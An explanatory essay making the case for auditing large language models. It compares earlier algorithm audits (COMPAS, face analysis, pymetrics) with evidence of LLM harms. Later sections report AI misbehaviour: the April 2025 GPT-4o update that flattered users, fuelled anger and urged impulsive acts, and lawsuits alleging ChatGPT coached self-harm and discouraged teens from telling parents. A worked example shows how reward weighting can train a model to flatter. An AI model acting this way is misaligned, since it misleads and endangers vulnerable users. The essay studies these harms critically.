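# The case for auditing large language models: how their ethical and social risks differ from those of earlier AI systems

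## What is an AI audit, and what is a large language model?

An AI audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the result to those concerned. The practice borrows from older trades, such as financial accounting and workplace safety inspection. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the field of study to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*. Most later work dealt with single-purpose systems, such as those that score job applicants or match faces.

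A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text or code in response to a prompt. The same model can translate a letter, write software, summarise a contract or compare a résumé with a job advertisement. Usually one company trains the model and many others build products on it. Since 2021, researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have argued that LLMs need their own audits, beyond those that auditors already perform on single-purpose systems.

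### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

People in the field use the words "assessing", "evaluating", "auditing" and "verifying" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them together as closely related practices. These practices overlap, but they give an outsider different grounds for trust.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, a system or the organisation operating it. It uses "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can include both, and adds a qualified examiner, a systematic procedure and a conclusion that other people can rely on. For example, an engineer who runs a benchmark (a fixed set of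 questions with scored answers) on the company's new model is carrying out an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent examiner has checked that the benchmark suits the purpose, judged the score against a standard or a stated risk, and reported the finding to those who depend on it. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise defines an evaluation as the test that auditors run on the model during the audit.

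In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove the system is safe, because a more inventive team might have succeeded. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends using red-teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

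A certificate is a formal statement that a product or company has met a standard. External audits usually supply the evidence for one, but an audit can also end in a list of problems and no certificate. Certification also requires a settled standard, and few exist for AI. In US aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a recognised quality-management system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI system audits, found that fewer than 5% of the works it covered refer to any established standard or certification, and around two-thirds describe proposals or concepts. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to stay valid only while the assumptions behind it hold.

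### Four distinctions

An AI audit can be internal or external. A unit inside the company that reports to its board conducts an internal audit, and an independent third party conducts an external one. Internal auditors can see the training data and design decisions, but they work for the company they are judging, and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are more credible but have less access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor. Whether the internal teams count as internal auditors will depend on whom they report to. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the external auditors to finish their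 work.

In a compliance audit, the examiner compares a system or organisation with an existing rule. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent audits where employers use AI to inform employment decisions. In a risk audit, the examiner starts without a complete list and looks for what could go wrong, such as whether a recruitment chatbot could reveal one applicant's details to another or invent a legal requirement. Compliance audits are easier to repeat and compare, but they need a baseline, which is hard to supply for a model that may be used in a clinic, a school and a law office.

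An AI audit can examine either the organisation that develops a system or the system itself. The first kind, a governance audit, is needed to find failures that show up only in company records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues mention one example, pressure on safety teams to approve a release early so that the company can meet its launch date. The second kind, a technology audit, tests the system. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four LLMs 210 résumés with known qualifications for 14 job roles. They changed the applicants' names but kept the qualifications fixed, so any change in the score had to come from the name. Technology audits of LLMs include model audits, which test the model itself, and application audits, which test a product built on it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds that current LLM audits focus on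 these two types.

An audit can take place before or after a model is released. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. An audit after release is too late to prevent the public from being exposed to such problems, but it lets the auditor observe how people actually use the product. It may be done once, at intervals, or continuously while the system runs.

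In practice, who audits a model tends to depend on when the audit happens. Developers do much of the testing before release, when only they have the model, and independent researchers mostly examine models that are already public.

### From raw text to a hiring tool and a chatbot

OpenAI's GPT models show how a company makes and sells an LLM. The work begins with pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens w₁ to w_T, the training process lowers the sum

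−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is large whenever the network gave the true next token a low probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own right answers, and that is why developers can use so much of it.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that this increase in size let GPT-3 take on a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor expected. At this stage, OpenAI controls which text goes in, what the filters remove, how large the model is and who may see the result.

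After pre-training, a model can continue text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and then usually on human judgements. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, the developer uses the ratings to estimate a reward function (a formula that predicts what raters will like), and further training shifts the model towards outputs with a higher reward. This method helped turn the first version of GPT-3 into InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. OpenAI still controls the whole process, including the instructions to the raters and the policy on which requests the model should refuse.

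The same line of models is used in different products. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions, sets the filters and can replace the underlying model, but it does not choose what people use ChatGPT for. A user may ask the same product for help with homework or about a lump under the arm.

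A hiring tool can be built on a model from another company. The job site Indeed wanted to tell job seekers why a particular vacancy suited them. It first put a few worked examples in each prompt to a GPT model, which changed the model's output but not its parameters. This worked, but the long prompts were expensive at Indeed's volume. According to OpenAI, the two companies then fine-tuned a smaller GPT model, training it further on a smaller dataset for this one use, and got similar results with 60% fewer tokens. The project team wrote guidelines for the content and labelled sample outputs. OpenAI had already shaped the model's general behaviour before the work with Indeed defined a good explanation of a job match.

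If the tool screens job applicants, the employer also affects the outcome. In the design that Roy and colleagues describe, the hiring organisation sets the job requirements, the rules for advancing candidates and the permissions for exceptions. The prompt and the form of the answer (a score, a yes or no, a ranking) also affect the outcome. For this reason, they treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system. Two employers could buy the same tool, built on the same model, and screen applicants quite differently.

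Control shifts further when a developer publishes open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta does this with its Llama models. ZenML's *Domain-Adapted Foundation Models for Enterprise-Scale LLM Deployment*, a summary of LinkedIn's own engineering account, describes how LinkedIn adapted one of them for its Hiring Assistant. LinkedIn took the version with eight billion parameters, trained it on about 200 million more tokens, some of them from its own data on jobs and careers, and then did its own preference and safety training. The model's safety scores fell after the first of these steps and recovered after the safety training. Nearly 90% of the Hiring Assistant's calls to language models come from the component that judges whether a candidate fits. An auditor who tested only Meta's published model would not have tested the model that assesses candidates.

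Before LLMs, according to *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), a single actor typically designed and deployed an advanced AI model for a single use. An auditor therefore knew whom to ask and what the system was for. With an LLM, the responsible party may be a developer who never heard of the product, a deployer who never saw the training data, or an employer who wrote one bad rule.

### Where the demand for LLM audits came from

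In 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people centred on Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind. The group divided a model's path to the public into five stages: creating data, curating it, training, adaptation and deployment. A different organisation may run each stage, and every product built on the model inherits its flaws. They wrote that deployed models which affect people's lives "should be subject to much more rigorous testing and auditing", but did not specify there who would audit what. They also warned against relying on audits that begin only after the main design and deployment decisions have been made.

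In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that companies like his should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and promised more detail later that year. These would be external audits in the terms set out above, but he did not specify a standard, or whether the auditor should examine the model or the company. In September 2026 OpenAI supported parts of a bill in the US Congress that would require independent audits of the largest companies' LLMs. This was its first backing for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

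Also in 2023, Mökander and colleagues tried to turn the call for audits into a procedure. Their proposal combines governance, model and application audits, and draws on methods for checking software companies' processes, testing computational models and certifying consumer goods. They left open who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results.

These three sources address different dangers. Altman was writing about artificial general intelligence, AI generally smarter than humans, and his sentence on audits appears beside suggestions about limiting the growth of computing power and deciding when to stop a training run. Mökander and colleagues begin with harms such as stereotyping, leaks of personal data, fraud and misplaced trust in a fluent model. A reader could find the evidence strong for one set of dangers and weak for the other, and the two might well require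 different auditors.

### The claim in three parts

**The risks are serious.** LLMs do enough harm, or could do enough, to justify the trouble and expense of independent scrutiny.

**The risks differ from those of earlier AI systems.** The case for audits designed for LLMs depends heavily on this claim. If an LLM in a hiring tool only repeats the biases of older hiring software, an auditor of hiring software can look for them. Mökander and colleagues grant that the challenges are "not necessarily distinct" from those of older language technology, and base the urgency on how widely people use LLMs and how general the models are. On that reading, the harms could be old ones that now reach more people and occur in more settings.

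Auditing is a suitable response only if auditors can measure the things people worry about, companies act on the findings, and no simpler rule would do the job better. Even if the risks are serious and new, a legislature might prefer to ban a use outright or make developers pay for the damage. Mökander and colleagues present auditing as one of several instruments, and wrote in 2023 that research had yet to show how well any of the proposed instruments work.

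## How were earlier AI systems audited, and what did those audits rely on?

The first audits of algorithms took their method from tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to test whether landlords treated people differently by race. Researchers later tested employers the same way, sending out pairs of equivalent résumés, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha", and comparing the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this approach on internet platforms.

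Their opening example was SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the US were using it to book flights on most airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the company arranged the rankings to often put its own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive. Its president told Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984, US regulators ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

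Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work as well for a modern platform, whose code can be too complicated to understand by reading. They described five kinds of audit, in which an auditor reads the code, asks users what they saw, sends the platform automated queries, creates fake users, or recruits real people to carry out set tasks. They thought the last was the most promising, partly because automated queries and fake accounts might break US computer-misuse law. They also pointed out that an algorithm and its data can together produce discrimination, so an auditor who has only the code may not find it.

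### Error rates by group

COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the vendor, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions and kept the exact calculation secret. A 2013 review of 19 such tools found that most had been through only one or two US validation studies, often by the people who developed them.

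ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its reporters tested COMPAS scores without seeing the formula behind them. They used a public-records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched these to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches. According to the guide from Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, the score predicted a new offence within two years, so the reporters counted new arrests over that period. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending for 7,214 people with enough follow-up.

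| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who had a medium or high score. For Black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795, or 45%, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people who had a low score, and it is higher for white defendants.

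Northpointe disputed the analysis. The last row of the table gives a reason to hesitate before calling the score biased: a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. Both results can be true at once. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, PPV the share of its medium and high scorers who are rearrested, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. The counts in the table then fit this identity:

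FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this sample, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When p differs between two groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate for both. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and an audit can't settle that by measurement alone.

Many other studies of fairness used ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) re-examined it and found an important error in the files built for the two-year analysis. Audits also need checking, and outsiders could check this one because they had the data.

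An auditor of face analysis can know the right answers in advance, whereas ProPublica had to wait two years to learn whether a prediction was right. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They first found that 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a high score on either collection reveals little about how well a product works for people with darker skin.

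They therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale. The researchers ran the portraits through the three products and compared the error rates.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
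| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first row might have thought any of these products was ready for use. Splitting the results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would also have hidden how badly the products did on darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin type alone does not explain its errors.

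Photo quality was another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included many people of both skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were of darker-skinned women.

### A hiring product that passed its audit

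Two independent teams have examined the hiring vendor Pymetrics, which makes it easier to see what an audit can miss. Pymetrics sells employers short online games that screen applicants by measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff also play the games. Pymetrics then trains a small statistical classifier, not an LLM, to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

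US regulators have a rule of thumb for tools like this. The auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The difference must also be too large to put down to chance. The usual test divides the gap between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by its standard error:

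z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is at least 1.96 and the ratio is below 0.8, the tool has an "adverse impact" on the group with the lower selection rate.

Pymetrics promised that every model it released would meet the four-fifths rule. In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University checked this promise with the company's cooperation. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that pymetrics paid for the work in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw any findings. Four of the eight people named on the paper worked for pymetrics, but the university team kept control of the tests and the results.

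The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not feed race or gender into the models. They then acted as a dishonest employer and supplied manipulated staff data to see whether a biased model could get through. It could not, because every route through the code ended at the fairness test. A careless or dishonest pymetrics employee could still have uploaded an untested model, because the software did not prevent this. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

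Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, but they listed its limits. The fairness test used a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players of its games, rather than applicants for the job in question. The auditors could not directly check whether this group resembled the applicants. Pymetrics said that it also tested its models on real applicants after release. The audit did not cover that testing, combinations of race and gender, or whether the games predict job performance.

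Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what had happened to real applicants. It used records of about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research.

Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of about 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), which passes. Another aggregate in the study, taken across positions, is 0.84 and also passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's data in a similar way and found nothing that would attract a regulator's attention.

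But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines treat each job separately. Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose that 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the model recommends 80 Black and 120 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67 with z = 4. For the second, it recommends 124 Black and 100 white applicants. The pooled rates are 51% and 55%, a ratio of 0.93, which would raise little concern. Yet the recommendations for the second job do nothing for the Black applicants who lost out on the first.

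Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) had an adverse impact on them, after correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the figure is 17.6%. The 82 positions drew 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had an adverse impact, and these drew 14.74% of their applications. When the researchers looked at race and gender together, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Some of the increase from 25.87% to 44% comes from comparing each group with the best-treated of a larger number of groups. The 2020 audit had left out this kind of combined analysis.

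About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount the problem, though they can't be sure that these applicants fared like those who gave their race. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers also had no data on whether the people the models recommended were better at the work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

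The 2020 auditors tested whether the company's code did what the company promised, and it did, so the 2026 findings do not show that the auditors made a mistake. The reference group may have differed too much from the people who applied, or the later checks on real applicants may have failed to catch the problem, but the published evidence does not show which. Sarah Bana, one of the 2026 researchers, had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. HR Dive quotes her as saying that buyers tend to take an audit's findings "at face value".

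### One vendor, many employers

The same data let the researchers examine whether a person rejected by one company gets a fresh chance at the next, which an audit of a single employer cannot show. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the following 330 days. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score at both.

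Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed to get a single recommendation. This is systemic rejection. To judge whether 4% is high, the researchers worked out what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all k positions is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ).

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rate, the formula would give about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. These figures are rough because the researchers used the actual rates for the positions each person had applied to. At every number of applications, they found more systemic rejection than would be expected if rejections were independent. The 4% for ten applications is only about 21 of 522 people. The result for four is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people,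 10% of whom got no recommendation.

This comparison may be flawed because people who get a job stop applying, so those with many applications may be the ones the models kept rejecting. A simulation largely avoids the problem. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom produced usable results. The least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. The researchers then drew models at random from those each applicant might plausibly have encountered. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

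It is less clear how pymetrics compares with ordinary hiring. The researchers reanalysed an audit study of the older kind, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. However, Kline and his co-authors had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that didn't share a vendor, because they are weak candidates for every job they try. The 2026 study had no measure of applicant quality, so it can't separate this effect from that of using one vendor.

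Even so, firms did rely on one vendor, Pymetrics. Monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, existed in hiring before companies began to build their screening tools on LLMs. HireVue was another large vendor, and by May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies were using its algorithms. Anyone who argues that LLMs need their own audits because so many firms depend on so few models has to explain what LLMs add to this existing problem.

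### What the auditors could take for granted

Each system these auditors examined had one task. COMPAS estimated the risk of a new offence, the face products assigned one of two labels, and each pymetrics model recommended people for a particular job. The auditors knew what each product was for and could often use the vendor's standard, as ProPublica did for its two-year definition of reoffending.

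The outputs were also easy to score. An auditor could compare a risk score with later arrests, compare a label with a known answer, or count recommendations, without reading thousands of paragraphs to decide whether each was good advice. The scoring still involved judgement, because an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime and two gender labels do not fit everyone. But once the auditors had chosen their measures and categories, other people could repeat the calculation.

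Auditors of earlier systems knew, or could find out, whom the system was judging. Broward County had a list of everyone it had scored, and pymetrics had a record of every applicant. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such list of the people whose faces the three products analysed, but they could choose which groups to compare and collect suitable portraits. The 2020 audit of pymetrics was weakest in identifying whom the system would judge, since it used a reference group in place of applicants who had not yet applied.

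Earlier audits relied on the model staying the same for long enough to test. A pymetrics model gives the same score every time it receives the same game results, and the 2026 simulation depended on that. Wilson and colleagues vouched for pymetrics' code only as it stood in the summer of 2020. The algorithms that choose what people see online were harder to audit, even well before ChatGPT. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the content they select as constantly changing.

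Finally, auditors could usually identify who had deployed the system. ProPublica knew that Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and the pymetrics records linked each position to an employer. The face products were an exception, because Microsoft, IBM and Face++ sold them as components for other companies to build into their own software. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that police might use such a component to identify suspects even if it wasn't designed for that. Their audit could show how often each product was wrong, but not what happened to people as a result.

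Audits missed important things even when most of these conditions held. Pymetrics' own pooled analysis missed the adverse impact at individual positions, and the 2020 audit did not examine real applicants. Nobody could have detected systemic rejection by examining one employer at a time. Researchers found it only because a vendor agreed to share its records for 156 employers, and they worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to do the same.

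## What harms have large language models caused, and how good is the evidence?

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks from LLMs in six areas. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and three universities finished the list in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They marked 11 risks as "observed" and ten as "anticipated", meaning that it was not yet known how likely the harm was or when it would occur.

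| Area | Observed by 2021 | Anticipated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaks of private information | Correct guesses about private traits; exposure of other sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False or misleading answers; material harm from them, as in medicine or law; advice that leads users to act unethically or illegally | None |
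| Malicious uses | None | Disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyber attacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Assistants that reinforce stereotypes | Over-reliance on systems that seem human; exploitation of users' trust |
| Automation, access and environment | Environmental cost of running the models; unequal access | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

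The word "observed" can mislead here. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate material harm from false medical advice with a medical chatbot built on GPT-3. Medical practitioners asked it whether an invented patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". For advice that leads users into wrongdoing, they cite tests in which GPT-3 was poor at predicting human moral judgements, but no case of a user who did anything wrong.

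Evidence of harm has to show both that the model produced a bad output and that the output left somebody worse off. Experiments are good for showing the first, because researchers can change one thing, such as the prompt, and compare the results. They can sometimes show the second, for instance by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation. Observational evidence records what happens in ordinary use, where researchers don't control what changes. An anecdote, such as one family's account or one chat log, can prove that something happened once, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens or what caused it.

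Weidinger and colleagues did not assess the benefits of LLMs and wrote that weighing those benefits against the risks would need a separate analysis. A chatbot's medical advice may be worse than a doctor's and still better than no advice. Any finding of harm therefore needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence about harms from conversing with chatbots has changed a great deal since 2021. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to trust a chatbot more if it seemed human, and to rely on it when this was unsafe. They had to draw on studies of customer-service bots and voice assistants, most of which did not use LLMs. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it made the model excessively agreeable.

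The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. The company had put its LLM GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the post-training separately, then combined them and evaluated the result.

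During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

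A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that training combines two signals as a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ is the main signal, r₂ is the signal from users' clicks, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training can produce a model that flatters users even if nobody intends it.

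OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The benchmark results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing the results with the old one, and users seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions on suicide and health. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

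The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before release in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

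OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The company watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

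This is good observational evidence of the first step, the bad output. OpenAI was describing its own mistake, had little reason to exaggerate it, and could compare the new version with the old. The evidence for the second step, harm to users, is much weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but did not report how many people had followed bad advice or been harmed. There is also no human baseline, and friends flatter each other too. Many people come to a chatbot for encouragement, which is often harmless and sometimes useful.

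The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users tend to like sycophantic ones. An outside auditor who had seen only OpenAI's scores would probably have approved the release too, but interviewing the testers might have revealed their doubts.

### The lawsuits and the alerts for parents

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

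These claims match the two conversational risks that Weidinger and colleagues had only anticipated. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend longer with it. The states want penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* notes that no court has established these allegations.

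*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits against the company, an earlier suit by Florida in June, and one by British Columbia in September. It adds that seven of the eight states' attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the comparable litigation against Meta in 2023. Neither the attorneys general's party nor the number who joined the Meta litigation is evidence of whether the allegations against OpenAI are true.

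OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry, and lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate versions of its models. It concedes that "no system can be perfect". In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate this version. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

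The suits rest on consumer protection law, and one of their central claims is that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. A court might accept this claim without deciding that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI gave the claim some support when it admitted, in its account of the April 2025 episode, that its release process had no test for sycophancy. But it promised to add one afterward, so the admission does not show what its testing was like in 2026.

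Causation is harder to prove, because a chat log can show what ChatGPT wrote to somebody who later died but not what that person would have done without it. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and among hundreds of millions of users some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, but those estimates don't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse. To measure that, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one with different safeguards. Until somebody does this, the evidence that chatbots contribute to suicide consists mainly of individual cases, some of which may be very strong but which can't establish how often this happens.

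Tests of chatbots offer firmer evidence about their safeguards. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025 with a mental health laboratory at Stanford University. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that the chatbots often gave suitable, scripted replies when a tester raised an obvious mental health problem in a brief exchange. In longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use them, the safeguards weakened, and the chatbots missed hints and got distracted. Common Sense Media acknowledged that the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm.

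Common Sense Media examined ChatGPT again in 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* describes its tests before and after the August launch. Before launch, some test accounts were for supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent account, and others were for supposed 17-year-olds without one. A parent must create an account and link it to the teenager's to receive notifications. Otherwise, the teenager still gets the teen version, but nobody gets an alert.

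Common Sense Media concluded that some of the protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. The same month, Chakarian reported that the alerts had failed in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Because this is a finding about a safeguard, it carries more weight than an unproven claim in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show how many real families missed a warning or whether a warning would have changed what happened.

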